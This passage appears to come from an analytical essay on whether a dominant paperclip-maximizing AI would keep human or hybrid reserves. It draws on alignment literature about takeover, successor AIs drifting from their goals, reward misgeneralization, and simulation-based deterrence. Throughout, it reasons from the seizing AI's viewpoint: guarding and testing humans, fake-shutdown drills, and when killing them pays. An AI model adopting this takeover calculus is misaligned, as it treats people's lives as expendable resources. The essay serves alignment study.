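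The event that stopped the AI could also kill the people in the habitat near Mars, even if none of them had an implant. A pulse that destroys electronics passes through a human body without much effect, but it could stop the pumps that supply the habitat's air. A large solar storm would add dangerous radiation, because the habitat lies outside the Earth's magnetic field. People on the Earth's surface, who can breathe without machinery, would be far better protected. The AI could give the habitat hand-operated valves and stored oxygen, but only if it had thought of the danger.

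The AI could make it much easier for 100,000 hybrids to repair an industry that spans the solar system. It could leave a small factory in a shielded vault, with a copy of its own software and printed instructions for switching both on. The hybrids would then need to restart only that factory, which could build the rest. This would work after a pulse. But if the AI had stopped because of a flaw in its software, the stored copy would probably contain the same flaw, and hybrids who followed the instructions would bring the problem back. They would have to find the flaw first, which takes far more skill than following the instructions.

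### Noticing what the AI has missed

Chakrabarti's argument for keeping several ways of thinking concerns whether hybrids could solve what the AI cannot. The letter suggests that a few people among billions produce ideas very different from any before them, while the rest sustain the civilisation that makes those few possible. It also raises the possibility that an AI's designers deliberately prevented it from inspecting parts of itself. An outsider might notice the effects of those parts when the AI could not.

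Gorbett and colleagues describe a similar blind spot in present systems. Suppose a model separately judges the statements "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If it accepts both, anyone can see that it has made a mistake without knowing any arithmetic. If it accepts only the false one, its answers are consistent, and no check for contradictions will catch the error. An AI that had removed every contradiction from its beliefs could still hold false beliefs like this one, and a mind that didn't share them could help.

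Elsewhere in the letter, Chakrabarti weakens the argument by appealing to kinship. Chakrabarti notes that AIs learned from human writing, so there may be a lot of continuity between the two kinds of mind. The more there is, the more likely they are to share blind spots. If outstanding individuals are as rare as Chakrabarti suggests, a settlement of 100,000 may also lack one when the AI needs one.

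### Integration against independence

Hybrids face a tradeoff that ordinary people don't, both in surviving and in solving what the AI cannot. A hybrid that relies more on machines like the AI's shares more of the AI's failures, but one that relies on them less can do less when the AI fails.

| | If a pulse burns out electronics | If a software fault spreads through networks | If the AI holds a false belief |
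|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an implant | Keeps whatever the brain can do alone | Is exposed if the implant takes updates from the AI | May disagree, unless the implant supplies the belief |
| Human–AI team | Loses its software but keeps its people | May act on bad advice from its own software | May disagree, unless people defer to the software |
| Uploaded mind | Stops, unless its hardware is shielded | Is exposed if it shares a network with the AI | May disagree, because it thinks as a person does |

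Hybrids can depend on machines for their survival, for their judgement, or for both. An uploaded mind can't survive without hardware, but if the copy is faithful, its judgement is as human as the original person's. It would be poor at making repairs after an electromagnetic pulse but might be a good critic of the AI. The people in a human–AI team would survive the loss of their software but may have taken their opinions from it. A person with an implant could fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on whether the implant only moves a robotic arm or also suggests what to think.

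A simple model shows when integration is worth the exposure. Let x, from 0 to 1, be a hybrid's reliance on machines of the AI's kind, and suppose that its chance of being able to repair the AI is also x. Let c be the share of the AI's failures that would disable a hybrid with complete reliance. A hybrid with reliance x then survives with probability 1 − cx, and its chance of restoring the AI is

r = x(1 − cx).

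If every failure spreads to such machines, so that c = 1, the best hybrid is half reliant on them and succeeds 25% of the time. If c = 0.8, the best reliance is about 0.63 and the hybrid succeeds 31% of the time. If c is a half or less, more integration is always better. The straight-line relationships are guesses, but the model shows that moderate integration isn't automatically the best compromise. The best level depends on how many of the AI's failures would spread, which the AI can't know for unknown risks.

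The AI could keep several kinds of hybrids instead of relying on one. Suppose closely integrated hybrids survive 20% of the AI's failures and can repair 90% of those, which makes r 18%. Loosely integrated hybrids survive 90% of the failures, including all those that the first group survives, but can repair only 10% of them, which makes r 9%. A reserve with both has about a 25% chance of restoring the AI, nearly the sum of the two, because the loosely integrated group can still attempt repairs when the other has not survived.

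Surviving the loss of the machines may also be less valuable than it seems, because people lose skills they stop using. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. When doctors there worked without the tool, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics introduced it. The study only compared two periods, so other changes may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a human–AI team that lost its software might be less capable than people who had never had any.

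Regular practice would help, and a reserve is unusually well suited to it. A hospital loses time whenever its doctors work without their best tools, but the AI doesn't need hybrids to produce anything on an ordinary day. Hybrids could disconnect their machines every other week and practise running the habitat by hand. A related danger, A. Nobody warns, is that an AI that controls its caretakers too tightly might leave them unable to improvise. The AI would therefore have to supervise hybrids loosely enough that they don't learn to wait for instructions.

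### Does the human part add anything?

If machines do all the useful work in a hybrid, the human part only adds mass. Most published comparisons of human–AI teams concern ordinary tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments dating from 2020 to 2023, before today's models. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at a task and to lose when the AI was better. A dominant AI would be better than people at nearly everything, so this pattern suggests that hybrids would be poor everyday partners for it.

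In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored about the same as doctors with only their usual resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 mostly failed to benefit from its better advice. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents this as the usual pattern in both diagnosis and chess, but gives no figures.

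The chess case is disputed. *Cyborg Periods*, an essay on how AI overtakes people in one field after another, places chess in the "AI period", in which human contributions are negligible or harmful. Commenters objected that in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can consult a program, a person can always play the program's move, so the pair need never do worse than the program. The reply was that a person can add so little that extra computing power would help more. Both points can be true. A team that knows when to defer to the program will do no worse than the program alone, but the doctors in Goh's trial evidently did not know when to defer.

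In Spiro's data, by contrast, the site's crowd of human forecasters outperformed all three AI models. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model. However, the models belong to an earlier generation, and a crowd of at least 20 forecasters per question has an advantage over any one forecaster, human or machine. Spiro also did not test people and AI working together.

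### Why a worse average does not settle it

Suppose the AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 10 wrong. Hybrids get 2,000 wrong, but they are right on five of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. If the AI could investigate every disagreement and settle it correctly, it would halve its errors, even though hybrids would be useless advisers by any ordinary measure and letting them decide would be disastrous.

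It would have to investigate 2,000 disagreements to find those five mistakes, or 400 for each mistake. That is worthwhile if a mistake would lose more than 400 times the resources an investigation uses, which could easily be true of a decision that might stop every factory for good. A comment on *Cyborg Periods* describes the same obstacle: if human advice is worse in 99.9% of cases, it may be hard to identify the other 0.1% reliably. The Colombian law study gives an example. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote picked the right answer for only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

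The AI might investigate all 2,000 disagreements and still learn nothing, because it would judge each one by the same reasoning that produced its mistake. Hybrids would need evidence the AI accepts, such as a measurement it can repeat or a proof it can check. They could more easily help the AI correct a miscalculated orbit than a flaw in how it weighs evidence, although that flaw might be more dangerous.

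These limits don't apply to hybrids who restart the AI after it has stopped. Once its machines go silent, the hybrids know that something is wrong, and they have no better adviser to defer to. Their record on ordinary days then hardly matters. A mechanic who loses to the AI in every game of chess and every diagnosis may still be able to replace a burnt-out cable, and the paperclip maker would need to know how often such a simple repair would be enough to restart it.

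## Could the AI get the same protection more cheaply or more safely?

The paperclip maker could seal a repair robot and a spare cable in a shielded box, so it wouldn't need a human mechanic to replace a burnt-out cable. The robot would need no air, food or schools. A reserve of hybrids makes sense only if they add something that such alternatives cannot.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would add nothing, because a superintelligence could design more varied minds that used less energy. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would keep people only if people were the best way to get something it wanted, and that people are not the best way to satisfy almost any preference it might have.

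*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the site, describes an AI that loves symmetry. Such an AI might not spare people, even though human bodies are symmetrical and people make a lot of wheels, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it prized human symmetry in particular, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the clones with few resources, much as farmers bred hens that lay faster and then put them in factory farms. Existing hybrids could therefore lose their place to machines or to hybrids that the AI had bred for the job.

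### What the AI could keep instead

| Substitute | What it could repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copies near other stars | Damage confined to the solar system | Same flaws as the original, and years away |
| Older versions held offline | A bad update, or goals that have drifted | Flaws that the old version already had |
| AIs of other designs | Flaws peculiar to the main AI's design | Possibly goals of their own |
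| Simple hardened machines | Shocks the AI has foreseen | Useless against anything else |
| Engineered organisms | Damage from events that destroy electronics | Little ability to diagnose a new fault |

Distant copies are the hardest to destroy, but their goals may change while they are unsupervised. The counter-letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* suggests regularly sending ships to neighbouring stars, perhaps every decade or century, carrying the AI's original instructions and the means to put down a rebellion. The AI on board could switch itself off for the voyage so that its goals have little time to change.

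Copies also help only if the AI cares about paperclips no matter who makes them. As Salib points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. An AI that wanted to bend as much metal as possible itself would gain nothing from a copy's work, and the copy would compete with it for supplies. Hybrids might be more useful to such an AI than a copy, because they could restart the original.

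Hardening machines against every possible danger is difficult because there are so many. Heylighen lists some obstacles to making paperclips, including termites, sunspots, nesting birds and concrete rot, and argues that no such list could be complete. Precautions also interfere with one another. For example, metal parts keep out termites but may rust, and replacing them with concrete prevents rust but may lead to rot. An AI would therefore want at least one repairer that could deal with surprises, though this could be a robot with its own capable mind.

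In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, predicts that a superintelligence would favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms because they can build things much faster than anything on a human scale. A microbe that regrew damaged wiring might survive a pulse that destroyed every circuit, but it couldn't work out why the wiring had failed. An organism capable of that would need something like a brain, and an AI that built one from human genes might end up with something close to a person.

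All of these take time to build. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* describes how an early transformative AI (a TAI) would rely on power plants that people run and on processors that wear out in about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to replace the processors is unwritten, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship. Such an AI would have no substitute for people for a while. The paperclip maker is well past that stage, since it has already taken Mercury apart without human help.

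### Counting only the extra protection

The AI would keep good substitutes whether or not it kept hybrids, so hybrids are useful only for failures the substitutes can't repair. Suppose hybrids can repair 10 of every 100 failures, and an older version of the AI, kept offline, can repair 60. Hybrids add only one repair if the older version can handle nine of their 10, but they add all 10 if it can handle none of them, even though they repair far fewer failures overall.

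In the earlier model, the best share for hybrids was k·ln(500), or about 6 parts in 100 million. If substitutes repair 99% of the AI's failures, and hybrids repair one in ten of the rest, the same rate as for failures in general, the 500 becomes 5 and the best share falls to k·ln(5), or about 1.6 parts in 100 million. If substitutes repair more than 99.8% of failures, the number in the bracket drops below 1 and the best share is zero.

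As substitutes cover more failures, the reserve's value falls much faster than its size. When they cover 99% of failures, the net gain in expected success drops about 200-fold, from 4.9 to 0.024 parts in a million.

The assumption that hybrids do equally well in the remaining failures could be wrong in either direction. Those failures might be hard for any mind, and if hybrids could repair only one in a hundred of them, the AI would keep no reserve. But the failures might come from a weakness that all the AI's machines have and people lack. If hybrids could repair half of them, the best share to reserve would be about 3.2 parts in 100 million.

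The energy that Yudkowsky and Soares's designed minds would save matters much less. In the original example, the whole reserve uses resources worth only about 1% of the protection it gives. If the AI could keep only one, hybrids would still be a better choice than a substitute that used no resources but gave less than about 99% as much protection.

### Would substitutes have the AI's blind spots?

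The AI may repeat its own mistakes in the substitutes it designs. If one emergency in a hundred comes from a flaw that the AI builds into everything it makes, no number of these substitutes can cover more than 99% of emergencies.

The hedge can therefore be justified even if substitutes work well. In the example, it is justified if substitutes miss more than one failure in 500 and hybrids handle the missed failures at least as well as the others.

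Variety does not guarantee that substitutes would catch those failures. Even programmers who worked separately made some of the same mistakes, and here a single AI would design every mind. It can't deliberately vary an assumption it doesn't know it is making, so its minds could be more diverse than people by any measure it chose and still all make the mistake that stops the factories.

The AI might avoid this problem by letting minds evolve in simulated worlds, much as human minds evolved in the real one, instead of designing them itself. But it would still choose the worlds and decide which minds to keep, so the minds could still reflect some of its assumptions.

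The AI might also remove its blind spots. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely, and suggest that one might find a way to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. But an AI would have to decide what needs fixing with its present judgement. According to the mathematical analysis in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an agent that is imperfect at choosing the best action can drift exponentially from its goals as it modifies itself, whereas a lack of knowledge alone doesn't cause such drift. If each redesign preserved 99% of the agreement with the original goal, only about 37% would remain after 100 redesigns.

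An older version of the AI kept offline would still have the original goal. But someone would have to notice that its successor's goals had drifted and switch the older version on, and the successor would have reason to stop them.

Human brains have an advantage over all of these because they come from a process the AI did not run. A hybrid may lose this advantage if the AI supplies its implants or software.

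### Would strong substitutes become rivals?

An AI of a different design might avoid the main AI's flaws but also want something other than paperclips. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as a general problem for any agent that builds a more powerful successor. It notes that even a successor without malice could cause problems, because the first agent may not fully understand its own goals and so may fail to pass them on.

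The economist Gans (2018) argued in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that a paperclip AI would hold back for this reason. He models a "jungle" in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing specialist AIs, so the fastest way for it to gain power is to switch on a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI, want more resources than it could spare, and put everything it seized into gaining more power instead of making paperclips. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research specialists, because they never become strong enough to rob it and it can withhold resources from them.

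Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could tell the specialist to fetch resources, hand them over and stop. He doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain it had finished. If it thought there was some chance it would be needed again, it would stay switched on and keep gathering power.

A powerful backup AI would pose a similar problem, so by this argument the main AI has a reason to prefer weak backups. How far the argument applies to a dominant AI depends on how that AI became dominant. Gans concedes that his result fails if a single AI can grow more powerful while holding itself to its original goals. An AI that became dominant this way might still be unable to trust a separate mind as strong as itself. But an AI that became dominant by creating powerful specialists and keeping them loyal can also create loyal backups.

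Salib calls Gans's assumptions contestable but reaches a similar conclusion without them. An AI trained to make paperclips might have learned to value bending metal instead. If it used the same training to build a more capable successor, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would be an improvement by the trainers' standard, but the first AI would see it as wasting metal. Salib cites a real case in which an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them even when it had far more keys than chests.

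Salib accepts that an AI that had solved the alignment problem could build stronger AIs without fear. A contributor to *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?*, a discussion of explosive self-improvement, thinks AIs would have a reasonable chance of solving it because they would be strongly motivated. A dominant AI would also have had plenty of time.

Even if the AI never solves the problem, Gans's argument is a reason to keep weak agents, whether or not they are hybrids. The AI could also keep weak AIs of unfamiliar designs. Hybrids with living brains are safer than such AIs in one respect, because a new human brain takes about twenty years to mature, while a weak AI might copy itself onto thousands of computers in an hour. Uploaded minds don't have this advantage.

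The greater danger is that weak hybrids would build a more powerful AI. By Gans's reasoning, they should be as reluctant to do this as the paperclip AI is, because the new AI could take everything they have. But in the story, people built the paperclip AI, so at least some humans were not reluctant enough.

### Does a robust mind need other minds?

If one AI can contain enough variety, it may not need other minds. Heylighen argues that living things are robust because they have no single utility function. They rely on many partly independent mechanisms, such as hunger, pain and fear, each of which responds to its own kind of opportunity or danger. These often conflict, which keeps any one of them from driving the organism to extremes. An animal approaching food may overrule its fear until it hears a twig crack, then fear takes over and it runs. Heylighen thinks a superintelligence would also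 need plural values to stay adaptive in an unpredictable world.

All the mechanisms in this example, including fear, belong to one animal, so it doesn't depend on a second. The AI could likewise have one part that seeks ore and another that watches for signs that its software is failing. Holding several values itself might therefore reduce the AI's need for hybrids, but wouldn't remove it. If the whole AI stopped, the part that watches for failure would stop too and couldn't restart it.

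Heylighen also describes variety among separate minds. He expects a "Global Brain" to develop, a network in which people and AIs make up for each other's limits, and he argues that no independent AI could gather enough knowledge of the world by itself. If he is right, people would be useful to an AI every day, not only in emergencies. But the paperclip maker has its own sensors and robots across the solar system, and it reached its position alone. An AI with many competing values would also be a different kind of agent from the paperclip maker. One of those values might favour hybrids directly, and then they wouldn't need to be useful.

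### Could the AI keep hybrids from becoming a threat?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks it would be easier for an AI to take those people apart than to build monitoring that clever people couldn't defeat. MIRI likewise expects an AI to remove its rivals if it can do so easily.

Hybrids could also help an existing rival. For example, a distant offshoot of the AI whose goals had drifted might offer them a habitat a hundred times larger in return for a map of the AI's defences. The AI could make a better offer only if it knew about the rival's.

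Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Carl Shulman added that several superintelligent guards per person would use little compared with what it takes to keep the person alive. The AI could also restrict particular abilities, which *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem* compares to building fences instead of killing every large animal. For example, it could let hybrids have repair tools but no chip factory, and keep a vault of the chips they would need for a rescue.

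In the earlier example, the AI could tolerate hybrids if they added no more than about a one-in-200,000 chance of a disaster that nobody repairs. If substitutes already cover 99% of failures, hybrids add less protection, and the limit falls to about one in 42 million. Christiano's figure is well below both limits, although it is an untested guess.

Guards make hybrids safe only while the guards are working. Once the AI has stopped for good, hybrids can do it no further harm. A temporary failure is more dangerous. Suppose substitutes fully repair 99% of the AI's failures but take a month each time, leaving hybrids unguarded for that month. If hybrids took over permanently in more than about one in 4,000 of those months, the AI would lose more by keeping them than it gained.

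A space habitat would make a takeover harder. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* warns that human rebels would have the advantage on an Earth-like planet, because they need only water, shelter and food, while machines depend on long supply chains that rebels could cut. In a space habitat, the AI could shut off the air or release a sedative. On a planet, hybrids would be less dangerous than ordinary people if they needed spare parts for their machine halves. But a habitat that depends on the AI for air may not survive if the AI fails.

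### Would the survivors bring the AI back?

Suppose the AI has failed completely and the hybrids near Mars know how to restart it. They are now the strongest party in the solar system for the first time, and they could keep all its resources for themselves. They could also restart the factories without restoring the AI's goals, since anyone skilled enough to repair its software might be able to rewrite it so that the factories made food and houses instead of paperclips.

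The example set v, the fraction of the AI's goal that a rescue recovers, at 0.5. This assumed that hybrids who could restore the AI's production would do so for the AI's benefit. If they do so only some of the time, v falls in proportion, and if they never do, v is zero. The table gives the best share in parts per 100 million, again assuming that hybrids do equally well in the remaining failures.

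| Chance that survivors restore the AI's goals | No substitutes | Substitutes repair 90% | Substitutes repair 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Without substitutes, the AI would keep a reserve even if only one in 400 groups of survivors would help it. With substitutes that repair 99% of failures, it would keep one only if more than one in five groups would help. A small reserve can be worth keeping when substitutes are good or survivors are unreliable, but it may not be when both are true.

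The AI could try to improve the odds by promising the hybrids a much larger habitat after a rescue. They would have to trust it to keep its word when it no longer needed them. MIRI observes that trade breaks down when one side has more to gain from overpowering the other than from trading, and here each side would be tempted in turn. Survivors offered 1% of the solar system could take the other 99% as well. Gans suggests that AIs might respect property because the rules would protect them more than breaking the rules would help them. But the AIs in his argument are too weak to take anything, and no such rule stopped the paperclip maker from taking Mercury. The AI's promise would be more believable if it expected to fail again, because it would then need the hybrids' help again.

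A. Nobody relies on hybrids' dependence on the AI, which gives survivors a stronger motive to restore it but makes them less likely to survive its failure. Closer integration with machines has a similar tradeoff, making hybrids better at repairs but more exposed. Let d be how much hybrids depend on the AI. If they survive its failure with probability 1 − d and choose to restore it with probability d, the chance that they do both is d(1 − d), which is at most 25%. If substitutes also cover 99% of failures, even this best case leaves hybrids a share of only about 0.2 parts in 100 million.

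The AI could protect itself better by making hybrids depend on something they could go without for years rather than hours. If their implants contained processors that wore out as fast as today's, hybrids would survive the failure and have about five to seven years to restore the supply of new ones. This would work only for hybrids who couldn't live without their implants, and even they might restart a single chip factory and leave the rest of the AI switched off.

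The AI could breed or train hybrids to want paperclips instead of giving them a reason to help. They might keep the human habits of thought that make them useful, since a mind can want what the AI wants and still notice different things. But the AI would face the same problem with hybrids that Salib describes with successors. For example, training might teach them to want the AI's approval, so they would obey while it was running but have no reason to make paperclips after it was gone.

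The hybrids' loyalty matters only when the AI has stopped, and it can't observe them then. But it could test them by pretending to stop. If 99 of every 100 apparent failures were drills, hybrids planning a takeover would have a 99% chance of exposing themselves, so even disloyal ones might begin repairs at once. The deterrent would last only as long as the longest drill. If no drill had ever lasted more than a year, hybrids who waited two years would have good reason to think the AI had really stopped.

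## Might more powerful minds judge how the AI treats weaker ones?

A paperclip-making AI that tests its hybrids by pretending to stop might wonder whether something stronger is testing it in the same way. By definition, nobody on Earth can force a dominant AI to do anything, but its solar system could be a simulation running on somebody else's computer. Or an alien civilisation's AI could arrive in a million years and judge how the dominant AI used its power.

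If a more powerful mind would reward the AI for sparing weaker ones, hybrids would be worth keeping even if they couldn't do any repairs. A repair robot couldn't take their place, because the AI would probably get no credit for sparing a machine it had built for the purpose. The AI can recognize the danger of being judged, but it doesn't know whether any judge exists or what that judge would want.

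### From a threat to an offer

In 2007, Rolf Nelson tried to deter a rogue AI with a public promise. As Turchin recounts, Nelson said that if people built a friendly AI, it would copy the rogue AI they might have built instead and run the copy in a simulation. If the copy destroyed the simulated humanity, the friendly AI would switch it off. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it would have a reason to spare humanity. Nelson also promised to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then to act as if he had made that one. Turchin objects that a rogue AI may not believe Nelson will have a friendly AI to ask.

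Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, listed weaknesses in his own proposal. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the question. Its builders might be so sure of their own reality that they programmed the AI to take its reality for granted. Or it might have a rule against letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments, even when complying would serve its other goals. Nelson thought the chance of success was small but not negligible.

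Bostrom called the general idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A captured AI thinks it may be in a simulation and tries to do what its simulators would reward. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) adds judges outside any simulation. It argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whichever beings' preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or a god. Even if the host can't reach an AI, it could influence that AI by predicting what it does and adjusting the host's own behaviour in places the AI cares about. Bostrom writes mainly about what people should build, but he expects superintelligences to follow the host's norms where that serves their own interests.

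Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turned Nelson's threat into an offer. If people keep control of their AI and settle much of the universe, they could simulate many worlds like ours, each about to build advanced AI, and watch what happens when an AI takes one over. The AI passes if it prevents rival AIs, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether its world is real before making the commitment, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on. An AI in the real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it might give up one planet for a good chance of getting ten.

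The offer is meant for a young AI. Matolcsi expects an AI to become more confident that its world is real as it expands, because simulators are less likely to simulate such a large world. His plan therefore depends on the AI committing early. The paperclip maker has already taken Mercury apart, so if it made no commitment before then, the possibility that it is in a simulation gives it less reason for restraint.

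In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin (2025) address the simulator. They suppose that it is a paperclip maximiser studying what kinds of AI biological species create, because it will meet such AIs as it expands. They ask it to keep the simulation running, partly because it may be in a simulation too, and partly because aliens whose AIs serve them may judge it by how it treated biological life. But their premise is bad for hybrids inside the simulation, because a simulator that wants to learn how AIs naturally behave has no obvious reason to reward a gentle AI.

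### One visitor, three decision theories

Whether a judge gives the AI a reason to spare hybrids depends on how the AI makes decisions. Suppose a paperclip-making AI has resources worth 1,000 units, and converting the hybrids' habitat would yield 1 unit. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a stronger AI will visit the solar system and either take all of the paperclip maker's resources or leave them alone.

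If the visitor will inspect the solar system on arrival and leave alone any AI that has spared its hybrids, the AI clearly does better by sparing them. It gives up 1 unit for a 1% chance of gaining 1,000, which is worth 10 units on average.

The choice is harder if the visitor decides what to do before it sets out, because nothing the AI does now can change that decision. The visitor may have studied the paperclip maker's design from a distance and based its decision on a forecast of whether the AI would spare hybrids.

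*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) describes causal decision theory as recommending the act with the best prospects, holding fixed whatever the agent can't control. The visitor's decision is already fixed, and converting the habitat adds 1 unit either way. An AI that follows causal decision theory therefore converts the hybrids.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by how good the worlds in which it performs that act are likely to be. If the visitor's forecasts are right 90% of the time, an AI that spares hybrids has a 90% chance of being left alone during a visit, while one that converts them has a 10% chance. The difference is worth 8 units on average, so an evidential AI spares them. It would do so if the forecasts were right more than 55% of the time.

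In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or modeled. The visitor's forecast contains such a model, so if the AI's procedure leads to sparing hybrids, an accurate forecast will predict that. An AI that follows this theory does the same calculation as the evidential one and reaches the same answer. In updateless decision theory, which is closely related, the agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its own situation.

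The last two approaches give different results when restraint and survival are linked only by a common cause. Suppose the visitor ignores both hybrids and forecasts, but one way of building AIs tends to make them both gentle and hard to conquer. Suppose also that, among AIs that visitors have attacked, 60% of those that spared weaker minds survived, compared with 40% of those that didn't. An evidential AI adds an average of 2 units to the value of sparing hybrids, because doing so is evidence that it will survive. A functional AI adds nothing, because the visitor's success depends on how the AI was built and not on its reasoning about hybrids.

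| How the visitor's behaviour is linked to the AI's choice | Causal AI | Evidential AI | Functional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor inspects the solar system on arrival | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| The visitor decided earlier, using an accurate forecast | Converts | Spares | Spares |
| One way of building AIs makes them both gentle and hard to conquer | Converts | Spares | Converts |

All three theories can also recommend destroying the hybrids when a judge might exist. A causal AI would convert them as soon as the visitor had left for good. An evidential AI would convert them, even at a small loss, if the survival figures were reversed, because ruthlessness would then be evidence of better survival odds. It would also convert them for the 1 unit if it had already read its own design and knew how hard it was to conquer, because its choice would then give it no further evidence. A functional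 AI would convert them if the visitor reasoned too differently from it for their choices to be linked. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) warns that radically different civilisations may have different decision theories, which would make any such link weak.

A functional AI might also consider sparing weaker minds as a policy. If strong AIs that reason as it does all follow that policy, it benefits whenever it turns out to be the weaker one. Suppose an AI gains 1,000 units by being spared and loses 1 by sparing another mind. The policy is then worthwhile if the AI expects to be the weaker party in more than about one meeting in a thousand. An AI certain it would always be the stronger party would gain nothing from the policy, unless it was updateless and still gave weight to situations it now knew it wasn't in.

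Simulations can give even an AI that reasons causally a reason to spare hybrids. If the visitor makes its forecast by running a simulation that the AI inside can't tell from reality, the paperclip maker has to consider that it may be the simulated AI, whose behaviour does cause the visitor's decision. If it puts the chance of that at 1 in 200, the real AI gains 5 units on average by sparing hybrids and loses about 1. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over might well reason causally, so he wants people to run the simulations instead of only promising a payment.

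Nobody knows which theory a dominant AI would follow. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues that their theory is wrong and says that the journal rejected the paper. Wei Dai, who proposed the updateless theory, wrote in the discussion of Matolcsi's essay that he no longer fully endorses it, though he knows of no specific theory that seems better. Competition would not necessarily favour such theories either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a theory can maximise expected utility by its own standard without helping the agents that follow it gain more resources.

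### When restraint pays

Let p be the probability that the AI's restraint will earn a reward, and let R be the reward's value. Let p′ and R′ be the same quantities for judges who prefer ruthlessness, and let c be what the AI gives up by keeping hybrids. Sparing them is worthwhile if

p·R − p′·R′ > c.

All three kinds of AI can use this formula, but a causal AI leaves out any judge whose decision it can no longer affect.

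In Matolcsi's offer, the AI gains ten planets if it is in the right kind of simulation and loses one if its world is real. If no judge prefers ruthlessness, the AI breaks even on average when the chance of such a simulation is 1 in 11. The habitat near Mars has less than one part in 10<sup>15</sup> of the Earth's mass, so if a judge would give the AI one Earth-sized planet in return for it, a chance of one in 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough for the AI to at least break even.

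This low threshold makes it hard to dismiss the argument just because it depends on many assumptions. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists the assumptions behind Bostrom's version, including that advanced civilisations are rational, that some can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about distant places, that others have reason to respect those preferences, and that an AI could discover them. If each of these five had only a one-in-ten chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would still be one in 100,000. The essay also describes civilisations that might not want to influence anyone, such as ones that hide from danger or sleep for billions of years until a colder universe lets them compute more efficiently. The possibility of such indifferent civilisations reduces both p and p′ but doesn't determine which is larger.

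The decision therefore depends on whether judges who reward restraint are more likely to exist, or offer larger rewards, than judges who reward ruthlessness. This is the symmetry objection again, but here the AI has some evidence about who the judges might be. Soares wrote that there is no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to people. Matolcsi replies that anyone who simulates Earth just before advanced AI arrives probably descends from Earth, and so is either a human civilisation that kept control of its AI or an AI that escaped control. He argues that the human civilisation has at least as good a reason to run the simulation as the escaped AI does.

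Bostrom gives some support to each side. He suggests that the host would care more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about its goals, since a cooperative AI could be a valuable trading partner. He also expects the host to let such an AI use some resources for its own purposes, so an AI that behaved well could still make some paperclips. But he points out that failures to align AIs might nearly always produce the same goal. If most of the host were AIs with that goal, it might welcome another one, and would presumably prefer it to use every ton of the habitat for the goal they shared.

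Cooperating with equals is also different from being gentle with the weak. A visitor looking for a trading partner may want to know whether the paperclip maker keeps its agreements, and sparing the hybrids may not show this, because the AI has made no agreement with them. A hostile visitor might even take a spared settlement as a sign of softness and attack. On the other hand, it is easier to see why somebody would reward a stranger for saving people than for destroying them. A civilisation that nearly lost to its own AI has a motive to rescue others in the same position. A rival paperclip maker gains nothing from the hybrids' deaths unless it also gets the paperclips. The evidence seems to favour judges who like restraint, but only if simulators or aliens with human-like concerns are common enough to outweigh the rest.

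### Could humanity afford the reward?

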